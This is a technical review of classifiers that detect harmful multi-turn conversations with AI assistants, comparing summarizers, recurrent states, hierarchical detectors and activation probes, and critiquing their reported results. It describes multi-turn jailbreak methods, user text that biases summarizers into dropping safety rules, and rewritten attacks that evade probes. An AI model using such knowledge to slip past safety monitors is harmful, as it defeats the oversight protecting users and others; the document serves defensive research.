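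Kim fine-tuned three eight-billion-parameter guard models on 779 conversations, about half of which were unsafe and all of which had at least eight user turns. Kim trained one version of each guard on full conversations and each of the others on a single template. The table shows their recall on SafeDialBench, a test set of 2,037 conversations, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python style |
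|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The paper's headline result is the 93.8% for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, which uses an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231 (94.6% fewer). But in eight of the nine comparisons, the compressed version had lower recall than the same guard trained on full conversations.

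The exception is also hard to explain by content. The hyphen and number templates contain exactly the same words, yet Qwen3Guard's recall was 93.8% with hyphens and 33.6% with numbers. When Kim trained it on all three templates together, its recall with hyphens fell to 31.4%. These jumps suggest that the guards reacted strongly to format. Details in the appendix also cast doubt on the result. Qwen3Guard scored 54.9% on full conversations in all three runs, which is unusual for separately trained models, and its hyphen result came from different random seeds than every other result in the table.

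Kim reports no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so we can't tell from the 93.8% whether Qwen3Guard learned to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. In a smaller test, Llama Guard 3 with the hyphen template caught 98.0% of 102 attacks and flagged one of 93 harmless conversations, but that was a single training run. The result did not carry over to SafeDialBench, where the same guard and template caught only 24.1% of attacks.

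The training savings also depend on how tokens are counted. Kim counts 169,153 tokens for the compressed training set and about 15.7 million for full conversations, 93 times as many. The larger figure includes the tokens needed to generate the assistant's replies. It also assumes that the guard trains on every partial conversation (the first turn, the first two turns and so on), while the compressed version uses each complete conversation once.

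With U tokens per user message, R per reply and n user turns, generating the replies and training on all partial conversations takes

n(n+1)/2 · U + n(n−1)/2 · R + n(n+1)/2 · (U + R)

tokens, compared with nU for M2S. For ten turns with 100 tokens per message, that is 21,000 against 1,000. But a live classifier must also judge unfinished conversations. If the compressed version trained on every partial list, it would need 5,500 tokens, and the advantage would fall from a factor of 21 to about 4.

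Removing the replies before classification still greatly shortens the input at every check, and any guard that accepts text could use the method. It may work less well for classifiers that read the assistant model's internals, because compressing a conversation into one message can weaken the signals they rely on.

### Errors that the verdict inherits

A classifier that reads a summary judges text that another model wrote, and it cannot correct that text. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that, for agents, what a summary keeps depends on the summarizer's judgment at that moment, and that nobody can detect an error from the summary alone. The summary does not show where something was left out. For example, the general-purpose summary of the angry man's conversation reads as a complete account of someone planning a journey.

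Invented details cause the opposite error and can persist for just as long. Each rewrite of a running summary starts from the assumption that every sentence in the previous version is true, so a false one can pass from rewrite to rewrite. If each rewrite adds a false and alarming detail with probability 0.5%, about 10% of harmless conversations will have at least one after 20 rewrites. A later harmless turn does not remove the false detail, and the user doesn't know it is there.

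Softened wording is harder to notice. Hua and colleagues compared human and machine summaries of the same 20 debates. All of the human summaries mentioned the speakers' tone and 75% mentioned a change in tone, compared with 75% and 50% of the machine summaries. The machine summaries included more about the topic, despite instructions not to. In one debate, a human wrote that a speaker "rudely invalidates" another's answer. The machine summary had the second speaker "perceiving" the questions as confrontational, which presents the rudeness as that speaker's impression. Describing the angry man as "upset about a breakup" would be a similar change, and would leave out both his anger and the hidden address.

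People make such omissions too. Early in the same project, when a single annotator read the transcript and wrote the summary, they consistently left out things that seemed obvious. The researchers solved this by having a second annotator, who had not read the transcript, ask questions about tone and write the final version. A designer could similarly ask a second model what information it would need to apply the policy, then look for the answers in the transcript.

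A summary can also state a user's claim as fact. If the man had written that he was a private investigator with a court order, the summary might record "the user is an investigator" instead of "the user says he is an investigator." After the next rewrite, nothing would show that this was only a claim. Requiring the summarizer to attribute such statements adds a few words.

Users can influence the summarizer because they write much of its input. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that text in an agent's history can bias a summarizer into leaving out a legitimate safety rule. A classifier that reads the transcript directly can also be manipulated, but a manipulated running summary affects every later verdict. To reduce this risk, Anthropic does not publish the exact instructions for its summarizer, which helps only while they stay secret. *Governance Decay* proposes pinning the rules so that their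 survival no longer depends on the summarizer. A harm classifier could apply the same principle to evidence. Software could copy decisive sentences word for word, with their turn numbers, into a record that the summarizer cannot rewrite. However, selecting those sentences can fail in the same way as summarizing.

### Privacy and human review

A short summary saves reviewers time. Hua and colleagues asked 20 students to predict which debates would turn hostile. Those who read the transcripts took an average of 132 seconds per debate and were right 60% of the time. With machine summaries, the students took 45 seconds and were right 59% of the time. But reviewers save this time by not reading the original, and a reviewer who reads the same flawed summary as the classifier will tend to make the same mistake. Hua and colleagues advise against using such summaries for automated moderation decisions.

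A reviewer can check a summary only if the original text still exists and the summary shows where to look, which is why Anthropic's reports include citations. In OpenAI's ordinary enforcement process, trained reviewers also go back to the text. After classifiers and reasoning models flag a conversation or account, the reviewers assess the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because automated systems may not fully capture intent (OpenAI, *Our commitment to community safety*, 2026).

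Deleting the transcript and keeping only the summary reduces the amount of text the company stores, but it also removes the evidence a user would need to contest a wrong summary. It doesn't necessarily improve privacy, because the summary can be more sensitive than the transcript. A single line recording that someone has talked about suicide reveals more at a glance than the hours of conversation around it. Anthropic therefore applies the same access controls to summaries as to the original text.

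Users have little control over safety notes in ChatGPT. They can view, correct or delete the summary in the ordinary memory feature, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The use of context for safety is separate from those settings and can also apply in temporary chats. Turning off memory does not disable it, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Neither page describes a way for users to read or correct a safety summary. One reason to withhold this access is that a person who plans to hurt someone could delete the warning, but without it, someone whom a note describes wrongly may never find out.

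Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI is testing for business customers whose prompts and replies it does not retain. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, in data that either stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a limited signal naming the type of activity. Its staff cannot read the content behind the signal, so they cannot check the verdict against the conversation unless the customer chooses to show it to them. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and share details with OpenAI to appeal. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has published few details about the system, including how it will handle false positives.

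## Can a learned numerical state replace the text?

A summarizer keeps the details its instructions specify, and a designer has to write those instructions before knowing which details will matter. A recurrent state is a list of numbers that a network updates after each turn. Training adjusts the network until those numbers help distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. The designer doesn't have to foresee that a hidden address might matter, provided that enough training conversations depend on similar details.

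DeepContext, from the security company Highflame, compresses the whole conversation into one fixed-size state. Hu and colleagues' detector, built at Zscaler, another security company, keeps a separate vector for each recent turn and compares the vectors with each other.

### One state for the whole conversation

DeepContext processes each new message in four steps.

1. An encoder turns the message into a vector eₜ of 1,024 numbers. The encoder is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. It produces a vector for each token, and DeepContext combines these into one, giving more weight to tokens that help to detect attacks.
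2. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines eₜ with the previous state hₜ₋₁ to produce the new state hₜ, which has 2,048 numbers.
3. A further layer expands the state to a longer vector, φ(hₜ), and the system appends eₜ to it.
4. A small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

A GRU is a small network with two gates. Each gate is a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each number in the state, and both depend on the new message and the old state. Albrethsen and colleagues use the standard equations:

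- Update gate: zₜ = σ(W_z eₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z). This sets how much of each number the unit will replace.
- Reset gate: rₜ = σ(W_r eₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r). This sets how much of the old state the unit uses when it works out a replacement.
- Candidate state: h̃ₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b). These are the proposed new values.
- New state: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ. This mixes old and proposed values.

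σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training sets the matrices W and U and the offsets b. Each number in the state keeps its old value where the update gate is 0 and is replaced by the candidate where the gate is 1.

Suppose one number in the state records whether somebody is avoiding the user, though single numbers in such a state rarely have so clear a meaning. The angry man's opening sets it to 0.72, and his twin's opening leaves it at 0. DeepContext's equations encode only the user's messages, so the state updates four more times before the check at turn 9. If the gate replaces 5% of the number with a candidate value of 0 at each update, the number is still about 0.59 at the check, and the two conversations are easy to tell apart. If the gate replaces 30%, the number falls to 0.17. After 40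 updates instead of four, even the 5% gate would leave only 0.09.

A recurrent state can lose a detail gradually, much as a running summary can. The state keeps a detail for a long time only if the update gate stays almost closed for the numbers that store it. The network can learn this only from long conversations in which an early detail decides the label.

The gates blend each message with older values, which can also weaken the signal from a blatantly harmful request. Appending eₜ gives the final network the latest message unblended. On JailbreakBench, which tests single messages with no history, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.98, against 0.88 for the next best system, Qwen3Guard. This is consistent with the eₜ shortcut working, but Albrethsen and colleagues did not test a version without it.

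DeepContext was trained on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, with only one pass through the data so that the network would not memorize the wording of known attacks.

### DeepContext's results

The main test uses the 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations used to compare a five-turn window with the full transcript. For the three larger guard models, the table shows the scores with the window, which were at least as high as those with the full transcript.

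| System | F1 | Recall | Precision | Average turns to detection | Latency per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
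| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

Based on their recall and precision, DeepContext flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations and Granite Guardian flagged about 25. DeepContext caught about 55 more of the 210 attacks at nearly the same false-positive rate. Its false-positive rate of about 3.5% would still be high for live use. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, DeepContext would raise about 42 false alarms for every attack it caught.

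The average numbers of turns to detection are hard to compare because they appear to cover only the attacks each system caught. Qwen3Guard has the lowest average but missed almost two thirds of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suspect it caught mainly the obvious ones. An average of 4.24 turns also doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after the assistant wrote something harmful.

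DeepContext's latency does not grow with the conversation, since each check processes one message and a fixed-size state. It took 19 ms per turn on both an A100, a powerful data-center GPU, and the much smaller T4, and 474 ms without a GPU. Its speed advantage over Granite Guardian is less certain, because the paper lists Granite Guardian's latency as 125 ms in the results table and 1,430 ms in the discussion, without explaining the difference. DeepContext is about seven times faster by the first figure and 75 times faster by the second.

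### How much of the gain comes from the state?

Albrethsen and colleagues conclude that state matters more than scale, but their experiment can't show this because they never tested DeepContext with the GRU removed. DeepContext also differs from the other systems in its encoder, its training data and its definition of the task. Some of the others were built for different tasks. Llama Guard, for example, classifies prompts and replies under a list of harm categories, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* warns that a low score at spotting hidden intent before any harmful text exists is not a defect of the classifier.

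Conversation length is another possible explanation, because the attacks in this test are typically longer than the harmless conversations and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns. The Louisville researchers who tested GradSafe recommend using harmless conversations that match the attacks in length. DeepContext's test set doesn't do this.

Some of the test data also come from three sources that appear in the training data. A third of the test attacks come from either XGuard-Train, a collection of machine-generated attacks, or a red-teaming event at the DEF CON security conference. A quarter of the harmless test conversations come from HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic. Albrethsen and colleagues state that no test conversation was in the training set, but using the same sources can still make a test easier.

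The published counts for XGuard don't quite fit that statement. The training table lists 30,674 XGuard conversations, and *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the whole collection as 30,695. The difference is 21, but the test set contains 35. The training table may show the size before the researchers removed the test samples, or the two papers may have used different versions of the collection. Outsiders cannot check because the full training set is proprietary.

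*SafeDream* includes the kind of comparison that the DeepContext paper lacks, but its input is the assistant model's internal activations, reduced to 69 numbers per turn, rather than encoded text. For each attack, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, which removes topic and length as easy ways to tell the two apart. They then compared three networks, once with the turns in order and once with the turns shuffled.

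| Network | ROC-AUC, turns in order | ROC-AUC, turns shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (attention over all turns so far) | 0.908 | 0.633 |
| GRU (recurrent state) | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| Network that processes each turn separately | 0.517 | 0.410 |

The network that processed turns separately did little better than guessing, while the GRU did much better. This gap is stronger evidence that carrying information between turns helps than anything in DeepContext's results. The transformer did better still, perhaps because it can use any earlier turn directly, while the GRU has only its latest state.

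Shuffling should hardly affect a network that scores each turn separately, yet its ROC-AUC fell by 0.107. The final score may depend on position, for example by giving extra weight to the last turn, or the figure may be noisy. The result also comes from a single assistant model, Qwen2.5-7B.

### A state of one number

Not every state needs 2,048 numbers. Yan and colleagues also keep a running total of risk, using a method from quality control called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

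Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Λₜ is the log-odds of the risk score for turn t, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Each turn that looks riskier than usual raises the total, and each safer turn lowers it, though never below zero. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose harmless turns usually score about 0.05, which gives κ = −3, and the alarm threshold is 8. A turn that scores 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.4 and adds 1.6 to the total. Five such turns bring the total to 8.1 and trigger the alarm, although no single score was high. An average would not work here, because *Peak + Accumulation* proves that a weighted average of turn scores never exceeds the highest one. A conversation in which every turn scores 0.2 therefore also scores 0.2, however long it continues.

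In *SafeDream*, the running total mainly prevented false alarms. Removing it raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. The full system raised its alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the assistant first produced harmful content. This lead time is a more useful measure of timing than the number of turns to detection.

This kind of total is easy to explain to a reviewer, but it only adds scores. If each score depends on one message alone, a question about a place to stay adds the same amount to the man's total as to his twin's, and the totals differ only by what his opening added. A GRU's old state, by contrast, affects how it processes the new message, so the same question can change the state differently after an angry opening.

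### One vector per turn

Hu and colleagues avoid compressing the whole conversation into one state. Their detector works in two levels, which is why they call it hierarchical.

At the lower level, an encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens, and produces one vector for the turn and vectors for its tokens. At the upper level, a small four-layer transformer processes the turn vectors together with an extra summary vector. In each layer, self-attention relates the turns to one another, and cross-attention relates them to the individual tokens. The network converts the summary vector into the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. It computes this probability before the assistant's latest reply, using the history up to the last user message.

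At turn 9 of the example, self-attention could relate the man's angry opening to his question about a place to stay, and cross-attention could then pick out the words about the hidden address. A GRU would have only what its state had kept of those words.

The two levels save a lot of computation. Encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens separately takes about 1.6 million token pairs per layer, compared with nearly 38 million for a single transformer that reads them together. Cross-attention from 25 vectors (24 turns and the summary) to all 6,144 tokens adds at most about 154,000. A system can also store the vectors for old turns and encode only the newest turn, since each turn is encoded independently. A sliding window of raw text can't reuse earlier work this way.

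Hu and colleagues first trained the upper level alone, then trained both levels together so that the encoder could adapt. They compared the detector with Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.7, then the company's flagship, on 14,038 test conversations, 5,856 of which were jailbreaks.

| System | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
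| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 91.7% | 3.8% |

The detector caught about 800 more jailbreaks than Opus 4.7 and raised about half as many false alarms. Because it was better on both measures, a different threshold for Opus 4.7 would not necessarily have closed the gap.

The detector's F1 on jailbreaks is 0.10 higher than Opus 4.7's, not 0.07 higher as Hu and colleagues claim. They report 0.9394 for the detector and 0.8691 for Opus 4.7, but the recall and precision in the table give Opus 4.7 an F1 of 0.840. The 0.8691 matches an average of the F1 scores for jailbreaks and safe conversations, while the detector's figure is for jailbreaks alone.

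### What each part of the detector contributes

Hu and colleagues also reran the same test with parts of the detector removed. In the simplest version, a linear classifier takes the plain average of the turn vectors as input.

| Version | ROC-AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 98.66% | 92.06% | 2.82% |
| Self-attention between turns only | 98.02% | 90.76% | 5.08% |
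| Cross-attention to tokens only | 96.70% | 78.30% | 2.96% |
| Average of turn vectors | 96.02% | 75.56% | 4.62% |

Comparing turns with each other accounts for most of the recall. Checking the original text as well adds little recall but removes almost half of the false alarms. Hu and colleagues explain that harmless tutorials can follow the same pattern as a gradual attack, with increasingly specific requests. The exact words help separate the two.

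The average of the turn vectors is a surprisingly strong baseline, reaching an ROC-AUC of 96.02% even though it ignores the order of the turns. In *SafeDream*, where the harmless conversations matched the attacks in topic, shuffling the turns reduced the transformer's score to 0.633. Most of the harmless conversations in Hu and colleagues' test are ordinary chats about science, programming or daily life, so topic alone may often be enough to tell them from attacks. The 8,182 conversations include only 388 harmless ones with the structure of an attack and 190 harmless discussions of security testing.

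Recall changed little with the number of layers, ranging from 89.81% to 92.06% for one to five layers with no steady trend. Hu and colleagues report the four-layer version, which did best on the same 14,038 conversations used for the main result. Choosing a design on the test set makes its score slightly higher than it would be on new data.

### Would it work on other people's conversations?

Both companies tested their products on data they had assembled. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of their 5,856 test jailbreaks (55%), and their training set covers the same kinds of attack. They removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing message, or a longer stretch, with a training conversation. This prevents a detector from scoring well by memorizing those passages, but it can still learn the style of the program that wrote the attacks. Opus 4.7 had no comparable training on these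 attack types.

Their definition of a jailbreak, which requires harmful content from the assistant, also leaves out the running example. The angry man gets ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so his conversation counts as safe, and training would push the detector to pass it. The design could relate his turns to each other, but the detector would learn to do this only if it were trained on conversations labeled for intent. The malicious part of DeepContext's training data seems to have the same gap, because the sources the paper names for it are mostly collections of attacks on assistants.

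Mishra and colleagues tested a learned detector on conversations unlike its training data. Their network, CRA-Net, receives three measurements after each turn:

- how far the conversation has moved from the user's first request;
- how much sensitive information has built up;
- whether the assistant has become less likely to refuse.

CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached an ROC-AUC of 0.919 on a test set of 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, all with three user turns. A version of Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.997 when given the full text.

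A small guard that reads everything can therefore beat a learned state, at least with only three user messages, when dilution is hardly a problem. Nobody has compared the two on conversations of forty turns, where a state ought to help most. A fixed weighted sum of the same three measurements reached only about 0.60 on the team's synthetic benchmark, so CRA-Net's advantage comes from how it learned to use them.

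Qwen3Guard's scores also depend heavily on the test. An 8-billion-parameter version caught only 36% of the attacks in DeepContext's test. The two figures measure different things, and each alone would give a very different impression of the model.

A learned state may also miss new types of attack, because it keeps only what helped with the training data. *TRACE* describes NBF-LLM, another detector with a learned state, which blocks the next message if it predicts that the message would push the conversation into an unsafe region. Its code is public, and its developers trained it on conversations from four attack methods, all run against GPT-3.5-turbo. Yan and colleagues warn that *SafeDream* may need retraining to catch new kinds of attack.

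### What the numbers cannot give back

DeepContext's state is the same size after 200 messages as after two, so it has to drop most of a long conversation. One relevant entry in the state could separate the man from his twin, but training may not produce that entry, and the gates may not preserve it. If that information is lost, the system cannot recover it without the transcript.

People cannot read the state. Albrethsen and colleagues call it a "compact, mathematical audit trail" and suggest that companies could monitor it instead of storing and reviewing long text logs. But an auditor cannot find the angry opening of a conversation in 2,048 numbers, and a user cannot dispute them. The score after each turn shows when the risk rose, but a reviewer needs the conversation itself to judge whether a decision was right. In one of the paper's examples, the system blocked a user at a score of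 0.54 after he asked the assistant who it thought he was. The researchers propose adding fixed rules to help explain decisions, and a readable record of the user's apparent intent would serve the same purpose.

The state also works only with the exact network that produced it, so after retraining, the system has to rebuild every open conversation's state from its text. A policy change requires retraining DeepContext and the hierarchical detector, because they learned their definition of harm from labels. A guard like Llama Guard instead receives the policy as text, which a designer can edit.

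The hierarchical detector keeps more of the conversation, but at most 24 turns and 256 tokens per turn. In the 40-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn, it would read about half of the text at the last check, and it would lose the man's first message at turn 25. If he had mentioned the hidden address only at the end of a long first message, the token limit might have removed it from the start.

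A system that still has the transcript can use a learned state to decide when a slower model should read all of it. If a recurrent state has kept some trace of turn 1, it can trigger this reading for the man alone, which a five-turn window cannot do. A trace too weak to justify blocking him could still be enough to justify reading the transcript.

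## Can a classifier reuse the assistant model's own reading of the conversation?

DeepContext's learned state needs a second network that processes the conversation alongside the assistant. But the assistant has already processed the same text to reply. An activation probe is a small classifier that reuses the results of that processing. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe turns the activations from one or more layers into a harm score.

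Each token's activations can draw on all the tokens before it, so at turn 9 the activations for the question about a place to stay can differ between the angry man and his twin, even though the words are the same. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that activations hold earlier context in compressed and filtered form. Training rewards the assistant for keeping what helps it write the reply, and it may need nothing from turn 1 to suggest a hotel.

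### From activations to a score

The simplest version is a linear probe with mean pooling:

p = σ((1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b)

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j and n is the number of tokens. The probe scores each token by multiplying each number in xⱼ by the matching weight in w and adding up the products. It averages these scores, adds the offset b, and uses σ to map the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b from labeled examples and leaves the assistant unchanged.

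In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for the model itself. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) treats the activations as requiring no extra computation, since the assistant computes them anyway. GradSafe also uses the model's internals, but it has to compute a gradient for each text it scores.

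A probe scores each of the thousands of tokens in a conversation, and a pooling rule combines those scores into one verdict.

| Pooling | Score of the conversation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all token scores | long harmless text outweighs a short harmful passage |
| Last token | score of the final token | earlier evidence counts only if the assistant carried it forward |
| Maximum | highest token score | one odd token can cause a false alarm |
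| Exponential moving average | highest value of Eⱼ = α · sⱼ + (1 − α) · Eⱼ₋₁, where sⱼ is the score of token j | a large α makes it behave much like the maximum |
| Sliding average | highest average over any k neighbouring tokens | never adds up evidence that is further apart |
| Attention | weighted average, with weights that the probe learns | the weights sum to 1, so many harmless tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones |

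Mean pooling brings back dilution. Suppose the probe flags a text when its pooled score is above 0, and a harmful passage has 100 tokens that score 3 each, while ordinary tokens score −1. With 200 ordinary tokens around the passage, the mean is 0.33 and the probe flags the text. With 900, the mean is −0.6 and the probe does not flag it. The maximum token score and the highest ten-token sliding average are 3 in both cases.

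Now suppose one stray token in a harmless text scores 3. The maximum is 3, so the probe raises a false alarm. The moving average with α = 0.5 reaches 1 and also raises one. The highest ten-token average is only −0.6, because the scores of the nine neighbouring tokens outweigh the stray token's score.

On short texts, probing the last token can work best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules for one type of probe across 20 domains, using texts of at most 512 tokens. The average ROC-AUC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the reply, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. These texts are too short to show how the rules would rank on a long conversation.

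### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on much longer inputs. The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its prompts. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens, and added only 41 multi-turn attacks.

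The long test prompts surrounded a short request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalated until they were openly malicious. A matching set of conversations about security followed a similar course but stayed harmless.

The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The last row gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an ordinary text classifier.

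| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
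| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The linear probe with mean pooling caught most short attacks but almost none of the long ones. Learned attention weights hardly helped. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 87.88% of long attacks, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' statement that it flags too much on long inputs.

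Taking maximums solved that problem but caused false positives on long prompts. One probe summed the highest token score for each of 20 learned weight vectors. It missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, since each of nearly a million tokens is another chance for a high score.

The researchers chose the sliding-window probe for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts. Training that attention probe cost 22 times as much because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit into the accelerators' memory.

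Better pooling helped less against multi-turn attacks. The probe with sliding windows missed 26.25% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many but flagged more of the harmless conversations. Every reported false-alarm rate is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the probe flagged seven of only 61 harmless conversations and Flash flagged twelve, so the difference in false alarms is uncertain.

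The training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probes had little chance to learn what such attacks look like. Pooling also limits them, because a ten-token window cannot add evidence from turn 1 to evidence from turn 9. In this it resembles the OR rule for text chunks, but a probe scores tokens whose activations may already reflect earlier turns. A probe could catch the angry man only if the assistant combined his opening with his later question inside its own layers. The Gemini test doesn't show whether this happens, since its attacks end in an openly malicious request.

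Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. These are about 8% of prompts according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower overall error, although the error bars overlap. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also includes a probe stage.

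The findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini products, but the system is still not robust to deliberate evasion. When another model rewrote short attacks to disguise them, the probe with sliding windows missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%.

### Harmfulness over the course of a conversation

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined whether the assistant's activations separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, and at which turn, in three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The attacks came from Crescendo, also used to test GradSafe, and two other automated methods, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches its aim indirectly and holds back the harmful content until late in the conversation. X-Teaming plans a strategy, then carries it out turn by turn.

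GPT-4o played the attacker, with up to ten turns per attempt and 20 attempts per goal.

For each model, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation vector of harmless cases from that of harmful ones, using the vectors at the last token of the user's message. A conversation's score is the projection of its vector onto this direction, so the method amounts to a simple linear probe. They computed the directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested them on 50 other harmful goals and 50 harmless ones.

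To find out where the evidence comes from, they gave each model four versions of the input:

- the full conversation up to that point;
- the current user message alone;
- the harmful goal after several harmless filler turns;
- the full conversation squeezed into one user message.

Harmful and harmless conversations were easier to separate at middle and late turns than at early ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Separation was best with the full conversation, and removing the history or squeezing everything into one message generally lowered the ROC-AUC. The paper shows the ROC-AUCs as bars without printed values, so they show the direction of the differences but not their size.

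Husieva and Alvarez suggest that late messages may simply state the harmful aim more openly. That could explain the improvement over time, but not why removing the history made the same final turn harder to classify. The harmless goals in their test, such as questions about rust on a bicycle and entry fees for the Grand Canyon, are not matched to the harmful ones by topic, so part of the separation may reflect the subject of the conversation. The study measures separation and does not test a working detector.

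A direction computed from one attack method generally worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved. Like a recurrent state, a probe trained on known attacks may therefore miss new ones. A second direction, which separates successful attacks from failed ones, was only weakly aligned with harmfulness. This is consistent with a model representing a conversation as harmful and answering anyway, in which case a probe could catch attacks that the assistant fails to refuse.

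### Probes that change their verdict as the context grows

Earlier work seems to contradict the geometry study. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on single prompts and replies. On unseen examples of the same kind, the probes classified 99.7% of tokens correctly for Llama 3 and 99.9% for a version hardened against jailbreaks.

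The Microsoft researchers then took five successful Crescendo attacks and scored only the assistant's final, harmful reply. They kept the reply the same and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model received. As the model received more exchanges, the probes classified a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful, even though the added context should have exposed the attack. The share usually dropped sharply when the first earlier exchange was added.

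Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the assistant's reply with probes trained only on single turns, while Husieva and Alvarez scored the user's message and got their best results from directions computed from multi-turn conversations. Added context may also lower every conversation's score while the threshold stays fixed, as can happen with guards on long transcripts.

The studies also disagree about the effect of putting a conversation into one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the reply scored almost the same either way, but they analyzed only five attacks on two versions of one model.

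The meaning of a direction may change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated true from false answers in Google's open model Gemma 3. They then replayed conversations in which the assistant took on a role, including one where it came to describe itself as a god. For questions related to the conversation, the direction reversed, so that true answers scored as false. Scores for answers to general science questions changed little. The effect was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, weaker at 12 billion and nearly absent at 4 billion.

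A direction for ethics also reversed after the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation showed a few reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues did not test probes for harmful requests and covered few conversations, but their results are a reason to test a probe at every stage of long conversations, including ones with role-play, before relying on a single threshold.

One response is to give the probe the change in activations as well as their current value. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on privacy guardrails for AI agents, defines the activation velocity at turn t as

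vₜ = (a(x₁, …, xₜ) − a(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) / Δt

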